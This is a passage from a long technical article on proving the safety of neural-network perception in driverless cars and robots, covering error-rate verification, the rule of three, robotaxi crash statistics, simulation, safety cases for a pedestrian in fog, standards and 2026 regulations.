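| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 0% | 29% |

Waite and colleagues consider the results close enough to make the model suitable for verification. But the simulation was too optimistic for all four controllers, and a car proved safe in an optimistic model can still be dangerous. The researchers left testing the verified system on a real car to future work.

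### Proofs from measured error rates

Another way to verify the whole system is to measure how often the network is wrong, without analysing how it works. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this separately for each environmental condition. Its main example is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way the aircraft is pointing. It estimated the direction correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones.

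The method divides the aircraft's possible positions and directions into 15 states. For each state, a table lists how often the network reported each possible answer on the test images. Combining this table with the controller and the aircraft's movement gives a matrix $P$, which contains the probability of moving from any state to any other in one time step. One further state represents failure, when the aircraft is more than 8 m from the line or points more than 35° away from it. After $H$ steps in the same light, the probabilities are

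$$P^H = \begin{pmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $b$ lists the probability of failure from each starting state and $A$ the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. For two stretches in succession, the failure probabilities are $b_1 + A_1 b_2$: the aircraft either fails in the first stretch or survives it and fails in the second. An engineer can therefore analyse each kind of light once and combine the results in any order. The initial analysis for TaxiNet took 80 seconds on a laptop.

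The table gives the highest failure probability over two stretches of 20 steps, if the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90 per cent:

| Light | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

Pooling the images hides the difference between a system that usually works and one that fails more than half the time, much as averaging over weather conditions does for a detector.

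If nobody knows in advance how the light will change, a more general rule still gives a limit. Suppose that from any starting point in some set, the probability of failure in one stretch is at most $\varepsilon$, and the aircraft's position after a successful stretch is still described by that set. The probability of failure within $k$ stretches is then at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For bright light, Watson and colleagues proved this with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which means the probability is at most 63 per cent after 100 stretches. The true probability may be much lower, but this kind of guarantee weakens quickly as the journey gets longer.

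In Watson and colleagues' second example, a simulated racing car with lidar has a calculated failure probability of exactly zero on any number of straight segments. The calculation uses 1,000 simulated observations of each state. If the network never made a certain dangerous error in those observations, the model treats the error as impossible, although it could still occur up to about three times in 1,000. The method also assumes that the network's errors depend only on the current state and conditions. Dirt on a lens can cause the same error in many successive frames, and the model would underestimate that risk. Watson and colleagues advise treating their error probabilities with skepticism.

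### The rule of three

The figure of three in 1,000 comes from a general rule about tests without failures. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

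If a system completes $n$ trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is at most about $3/n$. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials would be less than 5 per cent.

Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). People in the United States died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show that a driverless car is no worse, it would have to cover

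$$\frac{3.0}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

The required mileage is far higher for one particular kind of weather. If 1 per cent of driving takes place in dense fog, a fleet has to drive 27.5 billion miles to collect 275 million in fog, which would take the hundred cars 1,250 years. Developers can send cars to foggy places, but they still need the 275 million foggy miles. If human drivers have three times as many fatal crashes per mile in fog, showing that the cars match them takes a third of that distance, which is still about 92 million miles.

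The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. After a software update, earlier miles count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. The miles are also not fully independent, since a fleet may drive the same streets in the same weather thousands of times.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Robotaxis have now driven far enough to be usefully compared with human drivers on crashes that are more common than fatal ones. Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate.

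An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The study covers 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*. Collision Repair Mag gives the crash rates, and AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives the result for Austin.

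| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes counted | With a reported injury | Reportable to the police |
| Waymo cars, per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Overall difference | −82% | −68% |
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |

The independent rate is based on only 64 crashes, so its margin of error from chance alone spans roughly 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles. Even the upper end is far below the human rate. The Austin result is much less certain because its sample was small.

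The two human rates are surprisingly close, given that many police-reportable crashes injure nobody. Waymo adjusts its figure for human drivers to include the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Such differences may explain part of the gap between the two results for San Francisco, along with the different periods and types of crash. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall injury rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate.

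Neither comparison is conclusive about fatal crashes. Waymo's total is close to the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if there are no deaths, and the company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result on fatalities.

Waymo breaks its results down by city, severity and type of crash, but not by weather. It compares its cars with people driving in the same areas, which accounts for the local climate to some extent. But its cities get hardly any snow, so the data contain almost no evidence about driving in it. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. The independent study's published results are also broken down by city and type of crash.

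Injury crash rates for Waymo's cars and human drivers could feasibly be compared by weather. If 1 per cent of Waymo's miles were in fog, that would be 2.7 million miles. Over that distance, at their average rates, human drivers would have about ten injury crashes and Waymo's cars about two. But nobody can calculate the human crash rate in fog without a figure for how far people drive in it, and that figure is missing.

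Waymo can also suspend its service in severe weather, while the human figures include people who drove anyway. This biases the comparison somewhat in Waymo's favour, though probably not enough to explain such a large difference. The cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results are therefore strong evidence that this service has fewer crashes where and when it operates, but weak evidence about how well its detector works in dense fog.

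### Simulated miles and importance sampling

A simulator can produce as many foggy encounters as the developer wants, without endangering anyone. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

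Simulating encounters in the same proportions as on the road wastes most of the computing time. Suppose that 1 per cent of encounters happen in fog, and the car hits a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 foggy encounters and never in clear air. The overall collision rate is then one in a million, so producing 100 collisions would take about 100 million simulated encounters. If all the simulated encounters were foggy, it would take about one million.

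Importance sampling corrects for this deliberate choice of difficult cases. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of encounter $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate from $n$ simulated encounters is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise. In the example, foggy encounters are 100 times as common in the simulation as on the road, so each collision counts as one hundredth. The estimate is 100 × 0.01 divided by one million, which is again one in a million, from a hundredth of the simulations. A developer can save even more by also choosing dark coats and short distances more often.

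To use the formula, the developer must know how common each condition is on the road. The formula also misses failures in conditions the simulation never includes. For example, a million simulated encounters in fog with a clean lens would not reveal whether the car also hits pedestrians in clear air when its lens is dirty.

The estimate depends most seriously on the simulator's sensor model. If the real lidar has a film of water on its cover and misses pedestrians 100 times as often as the simulated one, the estimate is 100 times too low, however many encounters the developer simulates. The three lidars in Darmstadt, which responded very differently to the same weather, show how easily this can happen. Importance sampling makes the problem worse by concentrating the simulations on bad weather, where sensor models are least reliable.

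Matched tests in real fog can limit this error. If a developer records real encounters and simulates the same ones, then

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{the two outcomes differ})$$

Suppose the simulated failure rate in fog is one in 10,000, and the simulation agrees with reality in all of 300 matched encounters. By the rule of three, the outcomes could still differ in up to 1 per cent of cases, so the developer can claim only that the real failure rate in fog is below about 1 per cent. Reducing the possible rate of disagreement to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 matched encounters without a disagreement. Comparing the simulated and recorded sensor data directly could expose a poor sensor model much sooner, but a close match would not by itself give an upper limit on the failure rate.

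## Building a safety case for vehicles and robots

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless taxi, the top claim might be that the car poses an acceptable risk on city roads by day, at up to 50 km/h and in fog with at least 100 m of visibility. Engineers break this claim into narrower ones about the brakes, software, sensors and other parts, until each rests on something they can check, such as a proof or a test report.

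Developers often draw the argument as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the ends of the branches. The tree can look complete but still lack a step linking the evidence to the top claim. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) discusses an earlier template whose two sample claims are that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images. Nothing in the template connects the two figures, so a developer who raised the 87 per cent to 92 could not work out how the crash rate would change.

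### From crash risk to missed frames

Salay and colleagues fill this gap with a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It starts from the hazards that engineers have identified for the whole car and keeps those that a perception error could cause. For each hazard $i$, the developer estimates three quantities: how often the dangerous situation arises ($h_i$), how likely the detector is to make a hazardous series of errors in it ($m_i$), and how likely those errors are to end in a crash ($c_i$). The probability of a crash caused by perception is then at most

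$$\gamma_{\text{res}} + \sum_i h_i\,m_i\,c_i$$

where $\gamma_{\text{res}}$ is an allowance for hazards that nobody identified. One possible basis for the allowance is a list of crash types compiled for NHTSA, which covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes and so leaves 0.6 per cent. But the list describes crashes by human drivers, and a machine may have kinds of crash that people don't.

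Only $m_i$ depends directly on the detector. It is an average over the conditions that affect perception, such as rain, darkness or a crowded street, weighted by how often each occurs in the dangerous situation. These frequencies can depend on the hazard. For instance, poor visibility from rain is more likely when the road is slippery.

In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h in clear daylight and runs the lidar detector PointPillars at ten frames per second. The tracker keeps an object for nine missed frames before dropping it. Calculations and simulation showed that a 0.48 s interruption in braking, or about five frames, could cause a crash. For a crash to occur, the detector must therefore miss the stopped car in at least 14 of the 55 frames in the longest approach. Misses on other objects don't count toward the 14.

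| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on the chance of 14 misses | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3 per cent of all scenes but contribute 89 per cent of the calculated risk. The detector did slightly better in them than in other scenes, so their high share of the risk comes from having only 67 crowded frames to test on. More test data might remove most of that calculated risk without any change to the detector.

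The combined limit is about one crash in 10,000 approaches. The example assumes one approach every 500 m, which gives a crash every 5,000 km. By comparison, the human drivers in the IIHS comparison had one police-reportable crash in about 400,000 km. The estimate is deliberately cautious in some respects, since it assumes a stopped car at every junction and a crash whenever there are 14 misses. Salay and colleagues present it as a demonstration of the method and leave the acceptable level to the main safety case.

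The calculation could underestimate the risk of repeated errors because it treats misses as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If all the misses came from cars that the detector never finds, about 5 per cent of approaches would contain a hazardous series of misses, roughly 500 times the calculated limit.

### A pedestrian in fog

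The taxi's safety case needs a branch for a pedestrian standing in its lane in fog. The traffic figures below are illustrative, and a real developer would have to measure them.

Human drivers covering the same distance as Waymo's cars would have injured a pedestrian about once every 4.7 million km. Suppose the developer permits one collision per 100 million km from this hazard, about a twentieth of that rate. If 1 per cent of the driving is in fog, this allows one collision per million km driven in fog, almost five times the human average. Developers can't use the template to decide whether pedestrians should bear that extra risk on foggy days, because that is a value judgement.

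Suppose also that once every 10,000 km the taxi meets a pedestrian in its lane whom it will hit unless it brakes. One such encounter per million km then happens in fog, so perception may fail in at most one of every 100 foggy encounters.

The required distance comes from the stopping-distance formula. At 50 km/h on a wet road, with a 0.5 s delay and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the taxi needs 31 m to stop. If detection starts at 50 m, the detector processes 14 frames before the taxi reaches that distance. If the tracker needs five detections to confirm a pedestrian, it fails when the detector misses the pedestrian in ten or more of the 14 frames.

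If misses are independent from frame to frame, the detector can miss about 37 per cent of frames and still meet the requirement. If it either sees or misses the pedestrian throughout an encounter, it can miss only 1 per cent of frames. The requirement should apply to whole encounters, because a limit on single frames could be far too lax or far too strict.

The developer may be able to rule out some designs by calculation before any testing. According to the lidar equation, a lidar that can just detect a dark coat at 100 m in clear air can detect it only within about 35 m when visibility is 100 m. The taxi would then get three frames before it had to brake. Slowing to about 40 km/h would restore the 14 frames. Alternatively, the developer could show that the camera or radar detects the coat from 50 m.

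Failures caused by the monitor's misses also count towards the permitted failure rate. Suppose that one foggy encounter in ten is in fog denser than the 100 m limit, and that perception fails in half of these if the taxi doesn't slow down. A monitor that misses one dense fog bank in ten then causes failures in 0.5 per cent of all foggy encounters, half the total allowed. In fog within the limit, perception may then fail only about once in 180 encounters, even if the taxi always copes with the dense fog that the monitor detects.

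| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi meets a pedestrian in its lane in fog once per million km | Fleet recordings and weather records | People may cross differently when they can't see traffic |
| It can stop within 31 m | Braking tests on wet roads | Worn tyres, ice or a steeper road |
| Perception fails at most once in 180 encounters within the fog limit | About 540 varied test encounters without a failure | Clothing, postures and fog that the tests omitted |
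| The monitor overlooks at most one dense fog bank in ten | About 30 separate fog banks, all detected | Patchy fog and a film of water on the sensor |

The test counts come from the rule of three. A test track makes 540 encounters feasible, whereas a fleet would have to drive about 600 million km to meet that many pedestrians in fog within the limit. But track tests use dummies, which may be easier or harder to detect than people.

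Czarnecki and Salay treat test results like these as only one input to an estimate of perceptual uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about the true situation that remains after the system has interpreted its sensor data. They identify seven sources of it: an unclear concept, gaps in the development scenarios, scenes that hide information, the limits of the sensors, labelling errors, what the model has learned, and differences between development and operation. Moving tests from the road to a track can reduce the uncertainty from labelling errors, because the testers know exactly where the dummy is, but using a dummy and artificial fog can widen the difference from real operation.

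### The same miss under five standards

The safety standards carmakers use cover different causes of failure, so which one applies when a car fails to detect a pedestrian depends on why it failed.

| Standard | Example of a cause it covers | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, functional safety | A fault in the camera freezes the image | The standard gives targets for random hardware faults but no miss rate for a detector |
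| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | Every part works, but fog hides the pedestrian | The developer, who defines acceptance criteria and validation targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | The training data contained too few pedestrians in fog | The developer, who derives requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's safety requirements |
| UL 4600, safety cases for autonomous products | The argument overlooked fog on a wet road | The developer, who has to justify the choice to an independent assessor |
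| ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity | An attacker alters the sensor data inside the car | The developer, who assesses each threat and decides how to treat the risk |

ISO 26262 ranks hazards by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. For the highest rank, it suggests a target of fewer than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. A system can meet this target even if its network misses every pedestrian in fog, because the hardware is still running the network correctly.

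ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when a system has no faults. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as fog or low sun, that expose a weakness in the system. They then have to reduce the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The standard doesn't specify how many pedestrians a detector may miss in fog with 100 m of visibility. An acceptable number would depend on the car's speed, its other sensors and its operational design domain (ODD).

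ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for data, training and the assurance of AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. UL 4600 covers the whole safety case and has long lists of topics the case must address, but it doesn't set a road test for cars to pass.

Aiming light at a lidar from the roadside is an attack, so it belongs in a threat analysis, but it exploits a physical weakness of the sensor rather than a flaw in the car's computer security. The fog branch of the safety case and the security analysis should therefore share their assumptions about missing lidar points. Otherwise, each team may rely on the other to deal with the missing points.

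### Rules in force in late 2026

Regulators also let manufacturers set most numerical limits on perception. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is a partial exception. For speeds up to 60 km/h, it requires the system to detect at least 46 m ahead. That is slightly more than the 43 m the taxi would need to stop from 60 km/h on a wet road, under the assumptions made for it. The manufacturer must also have a strategy, such as reducing speed or handing over to the driver, for conditions that shorten the detection range.

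A different rule, *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), covers driver assistance. Manufacturers declare the conditions in which the assistance is designed to work, called system boundaries, and the driver remains responsible throughout. The rule therefore covers a system that stops assisting in dense fog, but does not require a system that can drive through fog.

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules, available on EUR-Lex, cover the manufacturer's safety management, the traffic scenarios to consider, the validation of simulation tools and the data that manufacturers must report once vehicles are in use. Authorities assess whether the safety concept deals with the relevant hazards.

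The United States has no federal approval procedure for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards, as it is doing with Tesla's warnings in poor visibility. The future standard for automatic emergency braking will require the system to warn the driver if a blocked sensor prevents it from meeting the performance requirements, but its track tests exclude rain and fog. NHTSA is seeking approval to reinstate crash reporting for automated driving and Level 2 assistance for three years, with fewer requirements.

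The UK and China have adopted rules that do not yet fully apply. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and the government has planned to start the full approval scheme in the second half of 2027. China published its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

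### The global rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for two matching sets of rules on automated driving, one for each of two international agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain all supported them. The rules don't cover driver assistance.

The version for countries that recognise one another's approvals, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in late 2026. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them have done so. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no direct legal force. Each country has to start its own process for adopting it, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that a country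 that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that both versions depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives the general standard as performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says that the manufacturer's description of the ODD must include weather and lighting, and that authorities can demand audits or further tests.

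For the foggy-pedestrian branch, the most important provisions concern coverage, which is how well the tests represent the ODD and its boundaries. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring the manufacturer to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". So the manufacturer chooses how many kinds of fog to test, and the authority decides whether that choice is reasonable. Foretellix, which sells coverage-measurement software, also claims that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation. The paragraphs it quotes don't support this, because they list real-world testing alongside simulation and track tests.

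Regulators were already discussing gaps in the regulation in October 2026. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs identifies requirements that lack matching assessment provisions. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a system may never produce a list of obstacles, in which case there would be no missed frames to count with ISCaP. The developer would then have to base the safety case on the car's behaviour alone.

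NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing. Draft guidance on interpreting the UN rules went to the vehicle-regulation forum's November session, so what "reasonable coverage" means in practice was still unsettled at the end of the year.

### Robots that can simply stop

A slow robot needs very little detection distance. The table uses the stopping-distance formula with a 0.5 s delay and plausible values for speed and braking:

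| Machine | Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement delivery robot | 6 km/h | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m |
| Driverless warehouse truck | 5.4 km/h | 1 m/s² | 1.9 m |
| Autonomous tractor | 10 km/h | 2 m/s² | 3.3 m |
| Mine haul truck | 40 km/h | 2 m/s² | 36 m |

In fog with 100 m of visibility, a lidar pulse loses only about 11 per cent of its strength travelling to an object 2 m away and back. Such fog therefore barely matters to a warehouse truck or a delivery robot, although it makes a car's braking distance critical.

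Warehouse trucks can also use a certified safety scanner, which monitors a fixed area in front of the vehicle with a laser and triggers a stop when anything enters it. The scanner doesn't classify objects or contain a neural network. Its product standard, IEC 61496-3, requires it to detect dark test objects that reflect only 1.8 per cent of the light. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, generally requires the function that detects people to reach performance level d, which corresponds to one dangerous failure per one million to ten million hours.

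A neural network can run alongside the scanner without affecting this guarantee. The network might recognise a person 10 m away and steer the truck around them, while the scanner stops the truck if anyone comes within 2 m. If the scanner covers the whole danger area, an error by the network delays the truck instead of causing an injury. But most scanners cover only one horizontal plane, so they may miss a raised fork, a shelf at head height or a hole in the floor.

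The scanner stops the vehicle if it detects too much dust or mud on its own window, and a dust cloud can also trigger a stop. These stops are safe, but a robot that stops every few minutes is of little use, and its operator may be tempted to shrink the protected area or bypass the scanner. The safety case should therefore limit false stops as well as missed obstacles. The failure rate for performance level d covers only equipment faults, so it does not include cases where a dust cloud hides a worker.

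On a farm, a scanner can't distinguish a child from the tall maize that the tractor is meant to drive through. The developer has to either make the tractor stop for every plant or rely on neural-network recognition, which nobody can certify in the same way as a scanner. ISO 18497 covers the safety of automated agricultural machinery, but it doesn't solve this problem. Fencing the field, driving more slowly or giving workers radio tags can reduce the problem, though a tag doesn't protect a child who wanders in.

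Mine operators rely heavily on keeping people away from the routes of autonomous vehicles. ISO 17757, the standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, includes access control and communication between vehicles in the safety system, along with perception. A haul truck needs about as much distance to stop as a city car, and it often drives in dust that can block a lidar. Excluding pedestrians from its route can reduce the risk far more than a small improvement in the detector. The safety case then depends on gates, radios and staff discipline, and needs evidence for each.

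Pavement robots operate among pedestrians with no fence between them, and the standards for these robots are less settled. ISO 13482 for personal care robots covers some of the same hazards, and UL 4600 can provide a structure for the safety case. At walking speed, a collision with an adult would rarely be fatal, but the robot must also detect toddlers, white canes and kerb edges.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear whether this requirement covers networks whose weights are fixed before delivery, which include most obstacle detectors.

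### When stopping is not safe

Stopping can itself be dangerous. A delivery robot that stops on a crossing may block a wheelchair user in front of traffic, and a truck that brakes hard with a tall load may drop it on someone. A haul truck that stops on a bend in thick dust depends on the next truck's sensors to avoid being hit. The safety case has to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing slowly in each of these situations.

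A car that stops in a live motorway lane is at severe risk of being hit from behind. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Model 3 cars that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to the regulator show that driver assistance was engaged, but the company redacted its account of what happened. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether a phantom obstacle, another fault or the driver caused either stop.

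Regulations require a planned response when an automated system can't continue. China's new standard, for example, requires a Level 3 system to try to reach the roadside if the driver doesn't take over, and to stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. But a car that can't use its cameras in fog may not be able to detect whether the hard shoulder is clear. Its safety case needs evidence that the remaining sensors can support the manoeuvre, as well as evidence that the car can detect the fog.

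The UN draft also had a gap in its reporting requirements. In April 2026, SAE, the engineering body that defined the automation levels, pointed out that the text required a report when a vehicle failed to reach its planned stopped state, but not when it reached that state in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). If a manufacturer counted every completed stop as a success, stopping in the fast lane would raise its success rate.

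### Can a safety case justify anything?

The main criticism of safety cases is that they can rationalise a decision already made. Nancy Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that people who try to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook other evidence. She recommends that engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe.

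The best-known example is a British military aircraft, a Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was complete on paper, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case had missed serious fire hazards. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

The foggy-pedestrian branch would be easy to manipulate in this way. If the developer assumed one pedestrian in the lane per 100,000 km instead of 10,000, the permitted failure rate would rise from 1 to 10 per cent. Leaving the monitor aside, 30 successful tests would then be enough, rather than 300. The arithmetic would still be correct, and a reviewer who checked only the test reports would find nothing wrong. Formal templates such as ISCaP make the assumption visible, but they can't establish which value is true.

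Independent assessment is one reply to this criticism. An assessor with no stake in the launch date can question the encounter rate, inspect the raw fog recordings and ask for tests that the developer would rather not run. UL 4600 calls for such an assessment, and approval authorities will make similar ones under the new UN regulation. Formal independence is not enough, however. The Nimrod programme had an independent adviser, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to check the safety case properly.

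Secrecy weakens the assessment further. The Dutch authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system under the UN rule on driver assistance in April 2026, but Popa reports that it sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Outside engineers can't tell whether the review considered fog, glare or late warnings, though the authority may have examined the evidence thoroughly and some of it may be commercially sensitive. Publishing the assumptions and the assessor's objections would reveal much less of the design than publishing the software.

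Monitoring in service can also correct a safety case, because results on the road don't depend on the developer's assumptions. In the fog example, a fleet that drives 100 million km a year would have about 100 relevant encounters and be allowed one failure. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, the fleet would have about ten collisions in the first year, which would clearly refute the claim, but only after people had been hit.

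Developers therefore also want early indicators. A European Commission presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs reports tests of two on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88 per cent, and the time to collision with 83 per cent. Both indicators depend on knowing where the obstacle is, so if the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, the car's log may show no near miss.

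For a detector, a better indicator is the distance at which it first confirms each pedestrian. The fleet can save the raw data from foggy drives, and a larger model or a human reviewer can search it for people the car detected late or not at all. Each confirmation closer than 31 m at 50 km/h counts against the claim, whether or not anyone was hurt. The same recordings show how often pedestrians stand in the lane, so they can also be used to check the assumed frequency that determines the permitted failure rate.

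SAE has proposed guidance that would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed such a risk within the declared ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). This would avoid a recall for every late detection, but it could also let a manufacturer reinterpret bad results after seeing them. The developer can prevent that by deciding before launch how it will respond to such results. For example, three late confirmations in 100 foggy encounters could automatically lower the taxi's speed in fog to 40 km/h until an assessor has reviewed the case.
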